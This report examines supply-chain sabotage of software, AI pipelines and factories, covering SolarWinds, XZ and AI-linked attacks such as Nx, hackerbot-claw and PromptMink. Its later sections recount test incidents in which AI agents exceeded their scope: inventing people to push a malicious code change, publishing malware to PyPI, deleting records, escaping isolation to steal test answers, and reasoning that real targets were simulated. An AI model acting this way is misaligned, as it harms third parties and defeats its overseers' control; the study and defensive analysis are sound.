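# AI-enabled sabotage of manufacturing and software supply chains, and how SBOMs and secure development practice resist it

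## Supply chains, sabotage and the parts AI can play

A software supply chain is everything used to make and deliver a program, including its source code, components from outside, the machines that assemble them, the public repositories that distribute the result, and later updates. In a supply-chain attack, someone corrupts one of these links, and the victims then install the compromised software themselves, usually from a supplier they have good reason to trust. The attacker's aim may be sabotage, which is a deliberate change that makes a product, process or system fail or misbehave. Sabotage can target factories as well as software, because a manufactured part also begins as a file and passes through a series of computers before it is made. Attackers can use artificial intelligence (AI), programmers can let it choose and install components for them, and AI models themselves have a long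 supply chain.

### From source code to update

Programmers at a small firm building a booking website might write only the code specific to bookings. For everything else, such as dates, charts and logins, they use dependencies, which are components that other people wrote and that the program needs to run. The programmers' tools download these from a package registry, a public store such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Most dependencies have dependencies of their own. The tools download these transitive dependencies automatically, and the programmers may never learn their names. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of packages on npm at over 3.57 million and cites an earlier estimate that installing an average package means implicitly trusting 79 packages from third parties.

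npm does little gatekeeping before publication. Its installer also runs any setup scripts that come with a package, with all the privileges of the person installing it, before that person has used any of the package's code. Only 2.2% of packages declare such scripts, but one of them deep in the tree of dependencies is enough.

Next the code goes to a CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline, an automated system that runs after each change. The pipeline fetches the dependencies, combines them with the firm's own code into files that a computer can run, tests the result and signs it. The digital signature lets a customer's computer check that a file came from the supplier and has not changed since it was signed. The pipeline then publishes the release, and customers' machines fetch it, often unattended.

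A supplier builds a release once and gives every customer a copy of the same file, so an attacker who changes the file before it is copied compromises every copy with one break-in. Attackers can also target a project's maintainers, who can approve changes and publish new versions. Anyone who takes over a maintainer's account can do the same. Attackers once used event-stream, an npm package with 2 million downloads a week, to steal the keys to Bitcoin wallets.

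### Two attacks that owed nothing to AI

SolarWinds, a software company, sells a product called Orion that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders entered its systems as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by the US Government Accountability Office. The US government has identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The intruders left the stored source code unchanged. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* describes a tool that inserted malicious code during the automated build, first as a trial in October 2019 and then in versions released between March and June 2020. The altered file contained a backdoor, which gave the intruders hidden remote access to a machine. It carried SolarWinds' genuine signature, and customers got it from the company's genuine update site, as the SANS Internet Storm Center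 pointed out. Nearly 18,000 customers received the update, by the count in GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021). SolarWinds puts the number actually hacked below 100, since some customers never installed the update, others ran it on servers with no internet connection, and the intruders pursued only a small number of the customers they could reach.

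XZ Utils is a free compression program found in many Linux systems, and Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, harmless improvements. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) uses emails and code records to reconstruct what followed. From April 2022 other correspondents, probably fictitious, complained that the project moved too slowly. They urged Collin, who had written of long-term mental health problems, to hand it to someone new. By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the code directly. In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version with a backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on affected machines without logging in. That version got into test editions of several Linux distributions before Andres Freund found the backdoor in March, more or less by luck. Alden's *How the XZ backdoor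 works* (2024) recounts that Freund was measuring performance when he noticed that failed logins took a lot of processor time. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* cautiously judged that he had caught the backdoor before anyone exploited it.

The SolarWinds and XZ attacks both passed the check that customers most often rely on, because the files did come from the real supplier. Reading the source code would also have been of limited help, since SolarWinds' repository was clean and one necessary piece of the XZ backdoor existed only in the published release. SolarWinds has since started building its software in three separate environments, with separate credentials, and comparing the results, so an intruder would have to repeat the tampering in each. This is a sensible response to the attack on SolarWinds, but it would not have stopped the XZ backdoor. Someone with the right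 to publish XZ releases supplied the malicious material, so three builds from the same release would have matched.

### From raw data to a released model

An AI development pipeline runs from data collection to the release of a trained model. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) traced the software behind each stage, and an attacker could interfere with it in many places.

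Developers gather training data from web crawls, commercial feeds and their own records. Anyone who can publish on a site that the crawler visits can try data poisoning, which means planting material in the training data to change how the trained model behaves. An intruder inside the company can alter the make-up of the dataset less conspicuously by changing one rule in the software that routes incoming data, without touching the sources or the training code. Filters then remove some of the material, and people or programs label the rest or rank possible answers from better to worse. False labels, reversed rankings or a doctored filter would all shape what the model learns.

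Training an AI model depends on other software, including frameworks such as PyTorch, drivers for the graphics processors and ready-made system images. A corrupted component can steal or destroy data, as it can in any software, or interfere with the training. Training produces a file of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Most organisations train someone else's weights further instead of training a large model from scratch, so a flaw that an attacker plants in the original weights may pass to the models built from them.

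Developers test each version of a model and use the scores to decide whether to release it. Someone who alters the test questions, the recorded scores or the pass mark could get a bad model released. Developers often upload the finished model to a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where others can download it. An attacker might swap the file there, or hide ordinary malicious code inside it. In February 2024 researchers disclosed roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face that would run an attacker's code on any machine that loaded them.

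To gauge the scale, Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference system of 48 open-source projects. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 transitive packages, and the full system contains about 392 million lines of code. For every line in the projects a developer would knowingly choose, dependencies add nearly four more. They selected projects to fill every role in the pipeline, so few companies will run exactly this stack. The count is still too low for the stack it covers, because it omits the transitive dependencies of C and C++ components.

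Model weights also can't be checked by rebuilding them, as ordinary software sometimes can. Two people who build the same source code in the same environment can, with care, get identical files, so a mismatch reveals tampering. Two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines give different weights, because small variations in the order of the arithmetic compound over millions of steps. A matching digital fingerprint is good evidence that nobody has changed a model file since its release, but it provides no evidence about how the model was trained.

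### From design file to finished part

A factory's chain is shorter and ends in a physical object. An engineer draws a part in a design program, which stores its shape, dimensions and permitted errors. A second program translates the drawing into machine instructions, such as the path of a cutting tool or the temperature of a printer's nozzle. The machine's controller carries out these instructions. Controllers are part of operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Inspectors or instruments then measure the finished part and compare it with the design.

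An attacker who alters a part's design file can give the part the wrong shape. Altering the manufacturing instructions can weaken the material without changing the shape, which is harder to see. A corrupted controller can depart from correct instructions, as it did when the Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. An attacker who can change the inspection records can make a bad part pass. Detection depends heavily on whether the inspector works from an independent copy of the design, because a part made from an altered file will match that file. The manufacturer cannot repair bad parts with a software update, so somebody has to find them and remove them from the aircraft or pump.

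### Theft, espionage and sabotage

The same corrupted link in a supply chain can let a thief steal money or data, a spy gather information unnoticed, or a saboteur break something. Some definitions of a supply-chain attack also include accidents. *Closing the Chain* (2025) counts vulnerabilities that enter dependencies unintentionally, such as the serious flaw in the logging component Log4j. Such flaws can do enormous harm, but they are not sabotage because nobody intended them.

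The primary purpose of the SolarWinds attack was espionage, according to GAO. Nobody found out what the owner of the XZ backdoor would have done with it. Most of the known cases are theft. The threats that Guo and colleagues list for npm include packages that harvest credentials, packages that mine cryptocurrency on the victim's machine, and scripts that install backdoors. On PyPI, a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service stayed up from March 2021 until its discovery in November 2024 and was downloaded 37,100 times, according to *CHASE* (2026). Early in 2026, attackers published a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a component of many AI systems, that stole cloud credentials and other secrets.

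But the access that allows theft would usually allow sabotage too. Code that can read a company's password files can often delete or change its other files. According to NetSec.news, attackers in 2017 added a backdoor to M.E.Doc, an accounting program from a Ukrainian vendor, and used it to install NotPetya, malware that wiped the customers' systems. Theft's prevalence probably has more to do with motive than difficulty, since a criminal can sell a stolen password but earns nothing from a ruined database unless the owner pays a ransom. Some sabotage may also be recorded as ordinary failure, because a cracked part or a model's wrong answers don't by themselves show whether someone caused the fault deliberately.

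### What AI changes

AI can be the attacker's tool. A person decides on the attack and has a model write the malicious code, look for weak suppliers or keep up a false identity. The XZ operation took years of plausible patches and emails from several invented people, and a language model can produce such text with little effort. It is less clear whether a model could also have earned Collin's trust, because the patches had to be good.

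Attackers can also get in through AI tools. A coding agent is an AI system that writes code, runs commands and installs packages with little human input, and anyone who can mislead the agent may get malicious code onto its owner's machine. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, which is called package hallucination. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a name that models tend to invent and waits for a person or agent to install it. An attacker can also put instructions in text that the agent reads while working, such as a web page. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose that the software around the agent should record where each instruction came from, and should never let the agent carry out a consequential action on its own when the instruction came from retrieved text. They concede that the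 rule fails if an attack also corrupts the record of origins, and they have checked it only on twelve cases in their own test suite.

In other attacks AI is the target, at any stage from data collection to the model hub. The attacker may want to make the model misbehave, or only to steal credentials left in the systems that build it, as in the LiteLLM attack.

The last possibility involves no human attacker. An agent with a legitimate task might break into a supplier's system or publish a harmful package because that looked like a way to finish the task. It is somewhat unclear whether this is sabotage, since the definition requires a deliberate change and people disagree about what an AI system intends. Observers can at least establish what the agent did and whether anyone had asked for it. Defenders can't prevent this kind of harm by screening out hostile instructions, because there are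 none, so their protection depends on how much the agent is permitted to do.

### Where the evidence comes from

Victims know the most about an attack on themselves, but they have customers, shareholders and lawsuits to consider when they describe it. In its informative account, SolarWinds also stresses how few customers the intruders hacked and how advanced the intruders were. Security Affairs' *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted* quotes a stock-exchange filing in which the company said fewer than 18,000 customers may have had the bad version installed. The company later said up to 18,000 had downloaded it, and GAO wrote in a summary that nearly 18,000 had received it. All three figures rest on the company's own estimate, so they don't independently confirm one another.

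Security vendors publish much of the rest. They see attacks that nobody else sees, and they sell protection against them. CrowdStrike, which was working for SolarWinds, published *SUNSPOT*, a detailed analysis of the tool that corrupted the Orion builds, on a page that ends by inviting readers to see its product in action. These interests don't make the analysis wrong, and other specialists can examine the same files. Claims about how common or novel a threat is deserve more suspicion, because outsiders can rarely check them and alarm helps vendors sell. Government reviewers have less to sell, but they depend on the records others kept. GAO found that some agencies had preserved their data less well than others, which limited what evidence could be collected.

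Researchers can use catalogues to count malicious packages, but the catalogues contain mistakes and include only packages that somebody caught. When three experts reviewed 7,787 supposedly malicious npm releases for Guo and colleagues, they rejected 1,367, more than one in six. Guo and colleagues found no attempt at evasion in 80.3% of the malicious releases they studied, and attributed this to the lack of compulsory scanning before publication. That is plausible, but the collection would also be missing releases from attackers careful enough to avoid detection.

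In controlled tests and laboratory demonstrations, researchers choose the target, the permissions and sometimes which safeguards to switch off. Their results show what can happen under those conditions, but not how often it happens elsewhere. AI companies that test their own models also have reputations and products to protect. Much of what is known about defences such as SBOMs (software bills of materials, machine-readable lists of a program's components) comes from surveys, which record what people say they do. Respondents are likely to be people who already care about security.

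## Reported attacks on software suppliers in which AI was used

The best evidence that AI was used in an attack is the prompt the attacker wrote or a log of what the model did next. Investigators seldom have either. More often they have the attacker's own claim or an analyst's guess based on the style of the code, and people come to treat these as fact as the story spreads. Attackers have mostly broken in by ordinary means, usually with a stolen token, a string of characters that lets a program act on someone's behalf much as a password would.

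### Nx, August 2025

In August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects, on npm. JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) reports that Nx has about 4 million downloads a week. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* summarises the project's official advisory, which traces the break-in to a flaw in one of the project's workflows on GitHub, a site where programmers store and develop code. A workflow is a series of steps, such as testing each change, that GitHub runs automatically for a project. The flaw let the attacker extract a token for publishing on npm. As with SolarWinds, the attacker left the stored source code unchanged.

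The malicious versions ran a script as soon as a developer installed them. According to Snyk, the script tried several AI coding agents that the developer might already have, including Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon's Q. It ran them with settings that bypassed their safeguards and prompted them to search the disk for sensitive files. The malware then posted the stolen data in new public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts. StepSecurity called this the first known case of malware using developers' AI tools in this way.

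The s1ngularity attack has better evidence of AI use than any other case. The malware contained the commands to the AI tools, and several security firms described them. How well the commands worked is less clear, and JFrog described only an attempt. *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025), a personal blog post, gives totals of 2,180 compromised GitHub accounts, 7,200 exposed repositories and 2,349 stolen credentials, from packages that were online for about four hours. These totals cover the whole attack, so they don't show how much the AI tools contributed. The malware was already running on the victims' machines before it called on any AI assistant, so the post's subtitle goes too far in blaming the victims' own assistants.

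Ordinary malware does the same job with a list of places to look. The program that attackers hid in the security scanner Trivy in March 2026 listed more than 50 sensitive file locations. An AI model could in principle find a password in a file that nobody had thought to list, but the attacker then depends on the victim having a suitable tool installed and on the model following the attacker's instructions. The Nx attackers also didn't need AI to exploit what they had stolen. StepSecurity reports that a second wave of attacks using the leaked credentials was under way by 28 August.

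### hackerbot-claw, February 2026

On 20 February 2026 someone created a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw. Its profile described an "autonomous security research agent" running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. Over the next ten days the account sent pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, to repositories belonging to Microsoft, the monitoring company Datadog and several open-source projects. Anyone can send a pull request, and many projects run automated workflows on each one. Some of the targets had configured these workflows to run a stranger's code with the project's own permissions.

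*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) was the first detailed report of the attacks and includes build logs from the affected projects. The attacking account tried to make nearly every target download and run much the same script, but used five different techniques, each fitted to the target's workflow. Sharma works for StepSecurity, which sells a product that blocks such downloads, and gives three different counts of the successes on the same page: at least four, five, and at least six of seven targets. The logs and other evidence show that the attacker's code ran at three projects and probably at two more. The evidence for one of the probable cases is that a step that should have taken milliseconds took over two and a half minutes. At another project, RustPython, the attack began to run but failed on an encoding error. Datadog has since confirmed attempts on two of its repositories, one of which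 Sharma did not list.

Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities, was damaged the most. Sharma reports, partly from Aqua's disclosure, that the attacker used a stolen token to make its repository private, delete years of releases and publish a suspicious file in a marketplace for code-editor extensions. Deleting the releases was sabotage, which is unusual among these cases.

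The evidence that an AI agent carried out these attacks comes mostly from the attacking account itself. Its profile names the model, and its description of its methods mentions an index of 47 kinds of flaw that it scans for. The build logs are good evidence of what ran on the victims' systems, but not of whether a model or a person wrote it. Robinson (2026), in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, a warning circulated by the Open Source Security Foundation, called the campaign autonomous. Upwind's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* went further and asserted that no human operator was needed for each attack, though it guessed that the owner was a professional security tester, not a criminal. An AI agent probably took part, because the profile's claim fits the variety of the attacks and nobody has offered evidence against it, but the attacker's claims are much weaker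 evidence that the campaign was fully autonomous.

The Trivy token may have been stolen before the automated campaign began. A throwaway account attacked the same weak workflow at Trivy about five hours before the campaign started, by the timeline in BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418*. It used a short script with a well-known method for extracting secrets from a running build, and BoostSecurity thinks this script most likely captured the token early on 27 February. Sharma instead dates the theft to the following day, when hackerbot-claw's own pull request ran and someone used the token nineteen minutes later. The token may have been stolen both times. A Trivy maintainer who studied the audit logs believes the same attacker was probably behind both accounts. The throwaway account had tried a similar attack on a test repository in January, weeks before hackerbot-claw existed, so a person may have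 worked out and rehearsed the method before handing it to a bot.

The campaign also targeted Claude Code, which a project called ambient-code used to review pull requests. The attacker, hackerbot-claw, replaced the project's instruction file with one that told Claude Code to make an unauthorised change and post a false approval. Claude Code recognised the attack and refused. It refused again when the attacker disguised the instructions as ordinary project policy. Sharma calls this the only defence that held, but the project had also restricted Claude Code to a few harmless commands, so it could not have changed the code even if it had tried. Two refusals by one model are encouraging, but they are little evidence of how often such attacks would succeed.

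### From Trivy to LiteLLM, March 2026

Aqua disclosed the February attack on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) concludes that the attacker kept access through those that still worked. Mondoo's vulnerability entry, *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), says only that the attacker could have used an old credential to steal the new ones, because Aqua had not revoked all the old ones at the same time.

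On 19 March the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy and tampered with a companion component that other projects use to run Trivy in their pipelines. Pipelines often refer to such a component by a version label, and whoever controls the repository can move the label to different code. The attacker moved 76 of 77 labels, so projects that had changed nothing began running malware that stole their secrets. The real scan then ran as usual. Aqua says it contained the attack within about three hours, but its list of exposure times shows that the companion component remained dangerous for nearly twelve. On 22 March the attacker published two more malicious versions.

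LiteLLM, the AI component whose backdoored release stole cloud credentials, ran Trivy as a security check in its own pipeline. Two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI on 24 March and stayed up for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the project believes the compromise came through Trivy. Google's open-source security team states this as fact in *Malicious code in litellm (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV.

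The path from the February break-in at Trivy to LiteLLM is therefore fairly well supported. GitGuardian describes the Trivy part as a single sequence of events that began with hackerbot-claw. That does not make LiteLLM a victim of an AI agent. Either AI or the throwaway account's script may have stolen the original token. Aqua's timeline of the March attack includes no role for AI, and an incomplete change of credentials made that attack possible. The attacker's identity is also uncertain. A comment in the March malware contains the name of TeamPCP, a group known for attacks on cloud systems. Aqua finds the attribution plausible because the methods match, but warns that the label could be false.

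### PromptMink

Another attack was discovered through a change made to a cryptocurrency trading program on 28 February 2026. In *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, written for the security firm ReversingLabs, Pezo reported that the change added a malicious package and that the record of the change listed Claude Opus as a co-author. The package posed as a data validation tool and stole secrets, which gave the attackers access to users' wallets. ReversingLabs named the campaign PromptMink and attributed it to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group that raises money for the government.

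The attackers used two layers of packages. As The Hacker News (2026) explains, the outer packages contained no malicious code but depended on others that did. If npm removed a malicious package, the attackers could publish a replacement and keep the outer package and its good reputation. A developer who read only the outer package's code would find nothing wrong.

The evidence for AI's role in PromptMink varies by claim. The record of the change is reasonable evidence that a coding agent helped to add the package, but it does not show why the agent chose it or whether a person had asked for it. ReversingLabs infers that the attackers designed the packages to attract coding agents. An article reposted on longform.social quotes its researchers describing an effort to make packages easier for agents to find and choose. Unlike slopsquatting, this does not depend on a model inventing a name. The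 attackers' own use of AI is also an inference. Blockport's *Famous Chollima used Claude Opus to push PromptMink* reports that ReversingLabs found long documentation and traces of AI-generated text in comments and files. Many honest programmers now leave the same traces, and long documentation also appeals to human readers.

Blockport also says in its title that the attackers used Claude Opus. Pezo's evidence for Claude is instead its name on the change to the trading program. Whether attackers or a developer used the model matters for defence. Its maker could try to stop attackers from using it to write malware, but that would not stop an honest developer's agent from installing a package that looks respectable. ReversingLabs established what the attackers could reach but did not quantify what they took.

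### Mastra, June 2026

Mastra is a framework for building AI agents and other AI applications. On 17 June 2026, an attacker used a genuine contributor's hijacked npm account to publish nearly all of the malicious versions of Mastra packages found in the attack. SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Blamed for Mastra NPM Supply Chain Attack* counts 141 packages in 45 minutes, and The Hacker News' *144 Mastra npm Packages Compromised via Hijacked Contributor Account* (2026) gives a total of up to 144, based on findings from four security firms. Each malicious version included a new dependency, named to resemble a popular date library, that fetched malware targeting cryptocurrency extensions.

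Microsoft (2026) attributed the attack with high confidence to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group that mainly attacks the financial sector. It based this on servers and methods that matched those used in the group's earlier operations. Microsoft also blames the group for the April 2026 compromise of Axios, a popular component that JavaScript programs use to exchange data over the web.

None of this evidence indicates that the attackers used AI. Mastra is connected with AI because its customers build AI systems, so their machines are likely to hold valuable credentials. The method was similar to PromptMink's, in which a harmless-looking package had a dependency that contained the malware. But PromptMink's attackers had to persuade a person or an AI agent to choose their package, while the Mastra attackers took over a trusted account and got their malware into packages that developers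 had already chosen.

### Comparable attacks with no established AI role

Attackers not known to have used AI have moved as fast as those who did, and have often reached further. Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads by itself), has struck npm repeatedly. It steals a developer's credentials, looks up which packages that developer can publish, and may then publish infected versions of them. Developers who install those versions can become the next victims. One wave, which the press called Mini Shai-Hulud, involved 314 packages, according to ilsoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda*. The same article describes Megalodon, a campaign that involved more than 5,500 GitHub repositories. By comparison, hackerbot-claw has eight known targets.

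Shai-Hulud can also destroy data. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) describes an infected release of a package from Tensorlake, a company that runs AI agents in isolated environments. Researchers caught the release on 8 October 2026, about 11 minutes after it appeared. The malware could monitor a stolen GitHub token and, under certain conditions, wipe the victim's home directory if someone revoked the token. Earlier versions had similar features. Revoking stolen tokens is the standard response to a theft, so victims who follow normal practice can trigger the wipe. The trigger is a fixed rule that any programmer could write. Tensorlake's isolated environments gave no protection because the malware ran when a developer installed the package on an ordinary machine.

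Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an attacker uploaded two malicious releases of a package that Microsoft publishes for building AI agents. The package has about 190,000 downloads a month. The attacker uploaded the second release after PyPI had quarantined the first and, as at Trivy, benefited from keeping access after the first attempt to shut them out. The malware collected stored credentials and requested new ones from cloud services, although StepSecurity found no confirmation that it obtained any.

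Other malware exploits AI coding assistants without relying on a model to read or decide anything. A worm called testmetest, which JFrog researchers found in 42 genuine GitHub repositories, uses features in these assistants that run commands automatically. The assistant starts the attacker's code, much as npm's installer can.

### What AI added

Speed, the most obvious advantage AI could give an attacker, is hard to find in these cases. The Mastra attacker published about three packages a minute, which a simple script can do. hackerbot-claw took six attempts over 18 hours to steal a token from awesome-go, a popular list of software, and the first four failed. That is slow for an automated attack, although a person working in their spare time would probably have taken longer.

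The evidence that AI added skill is somewhat stronger. If its profile is truthful, hackerbot-claw read different workflows and adapted its method to each. Ordinary scanners can find such flaws, but a person usually has to exploit them. The flaws were well known, however. BoostSecurity's automated scanner had flagged the one at Trivy on 29 November 2025, three months before the attack, and the company says the free version of its tool would have found it too. A competent person could have attacked eight repositories in the time the campaign took. Using an agent would matter more in an attack on eight thousand, because it can repeat this work with far less effort than a person.

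In the Nx attack, AI replaced a list of file locations, and in PromptMink it may have written the documentation. Both uses save labour on tasks that attackers could already do. The new element in PromptMink is a coding agent on the victim's side, which may install a package without a person having looked at it. This is only one case, though, and people have installed bad packages for years without AI. So far AI's contribution looks modest next to that of stolen tokens and badly configured workflows. This could change quickly as agents improve, and public reports would be slow to show it, because attackers who don't advertise their use of AI may leave no trace of it.

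### Why counts of attacks mislead

Security firms often cite counts of malicious packages to support claims about AI. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Amazon had linked a surge in attacks on open-source software to a North Korean group. The article also carried a warning that generative AI was already changing what malicious packages look like. Both statements may be true even if AI did not cause the surge. If attackers now write code with AI, as many other programmers do, their packages will look different even if they publish no more of them and fool no more people.

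Attacks can also be discovered years after they begin. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious npm packages that one operation had published since August 2023. Researchers at the security firm Checkmarx exposed the operation only in October 2026, so a chart of attacks by date of discovery would put all eight packages in 2026. Clubic's *MALFEX* adds that three of the packages were still available when the researchers last checked, and that the OSV database had no warning about two of them. One of those two accounted for over 90% of the campaign's downloads, so a count based on that database would have missed most of the campaign's reach. The number of known malicious packages also rises when researchers search more, even if attackers do nothing new.

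The choice of unit matters as much. Mastra is one attack when counted by break-ins, or about 144 when counted by packages. A single campaign in May 2026 published more than 2,000 packages on RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, and would outweigh a year of smaller incidents in a package count. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) reports that investigators have linked that campaign to AI agents. Counts can also change within one investigation. For testmetest, the firm SafeDep first found 18 packages, and JFrog later listed 25, some of whose releases were harmless. JFrog's count of affected repositories rose from 26 to 42 when it checked the same owners' other projects.

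The label "AI attack" is even looser. It can cover malware that sends prompts to a model, as in Nx, an agent that claims to choose its own targets, as in hackerbot-claw, or the theft of passwords from a company that happens to make AI tools. A firm that uses the broadest meaning will report a steep rise in AI attacks as more companies start to make and use AI tools, even if attackers don't change their methods.

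## AI agents that attacked software supply chains during tests

Researchers who test an AI agent have evidence that investigators of real attacks usually lack, because they write the prompt and record the agent's commands. They can often also read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. In July and August 2026, testers and AI companies disclosed that in several tests, agents ordered to attack a simulated network had gone beyond their orders and attacked real people and companies. At least two had also tried, again without orders, to get malicious code into software that others use.

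### The AISI incident, July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how dangerous the most capable AI models could be. In late July 2026 it set agents a capture-the-flag exercise on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or measuring attacks. Each agent had to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to approved organisations, took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

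Most of the actions came from one Mythos 5 agent. After failing to get into the range directly, it decided to get in through a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, proposed a code change that contained malware, and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. It also messaged real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. The plan resembled the XZ attack, which took Jia Tan years, but the agent needed at most four days. The attempt failed because the maintainer recognised the malicious code and rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm, but warned that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

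The runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind. OpenAI (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol also used a GitHub token that another company's agent had left in public. The rate of ten runs in 122 is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would start such an attack on its own.

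AISI deliberately made the test permissive. It gave the agents open internet access to download tools, so they did not have to escape from anything. It also switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in public versions of the models. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds, but gave no rules for using the internet. In a number of runs, AISI also misconfigured the prompt, which led the agent to treat the task as impossible within its limits. That error can't be the whole explanation, because agents in some other runs misbehaved even though they had all the information they needed.

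It is unclear how far the main agent recognised that its targets were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent thought it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", but the agent still treated the developers as part of the exercise.

### A malicious package on PyPI

On 30 July, two days after AISI discovered its incident, Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real systems in three incidents during capture-the-flag tests built by an outside partner. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

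Anthropic considers the incident with Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model made a considerable effort to open an account on PyPI, then published three versions of a malicious package, which 15 systems installed. It used credentials from one of those systems to get into a real security vendor's database. This attack got further than the one in AISI's test, where the agent needed a maintainer's approval, which PyPI doesn't require for a new package.

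Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation, and the company took this as evidence that the model believed so. In September, Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards that answer, and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

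Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident after editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model individual results from the incident, without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the agent had been during its task. That comparison is somewhat unfair because only the agent had read the prompt, which said it had no internet access. The editing experiments are better evidence because the model kept its original context and still continued despite clearer signs that the internet was real.

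Of the other two models, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as permitted because the company's name resembled the fictional target's. It downloaded user data and deleted records. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. The other, an internal research model, stopped its attack as soon as it identified the systems as real, though it continued in most reruns.

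Anthropic then built a simulated capture-the-flag task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The later models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so they might have held back in some of those runs if the target had been real.

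Such incidents can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems. The company later searched roughly 481 million transcripts from its tests and training and found no other cases as serious.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment. In *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*, Thubron reports that they exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, broke into Hugging Face and compromised accounts on four other services in a campaign that lasted more than four days. According to Thubron, they were trying to steal the answers to the test. Stealing the answers does not involve tampering with the models that others download from Hugging Face, but an attacker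 who wanted to do that might begin with a similar break-in.

### Replaying the AISI incident

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that AISI published on 23 October, examines the moment just before the agent submitted its malicious code. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so agents on long tasks periodically summarise their earlier work. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task. A simulator produced the responses to the model's commands, so nothing reached the internet.

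After about four edits, more than half of Mythos 5's responses described an attack as harmful and out of scope. But when the researchers let the model continue, it attacked in every sample they observed, even after 16 edits. They then added a section to the summary prohibiting attacks, and the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The explicit prohibition was far more effective than evidence of harm, but 12% is still a high rate of violations.

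When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated than any other model they compared. For example, it treated the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers who use such assistants keep the same files. The researchers compiled 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to complete the task, though they admit this is hard to establish.

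Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, often attacked in conditions where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm.
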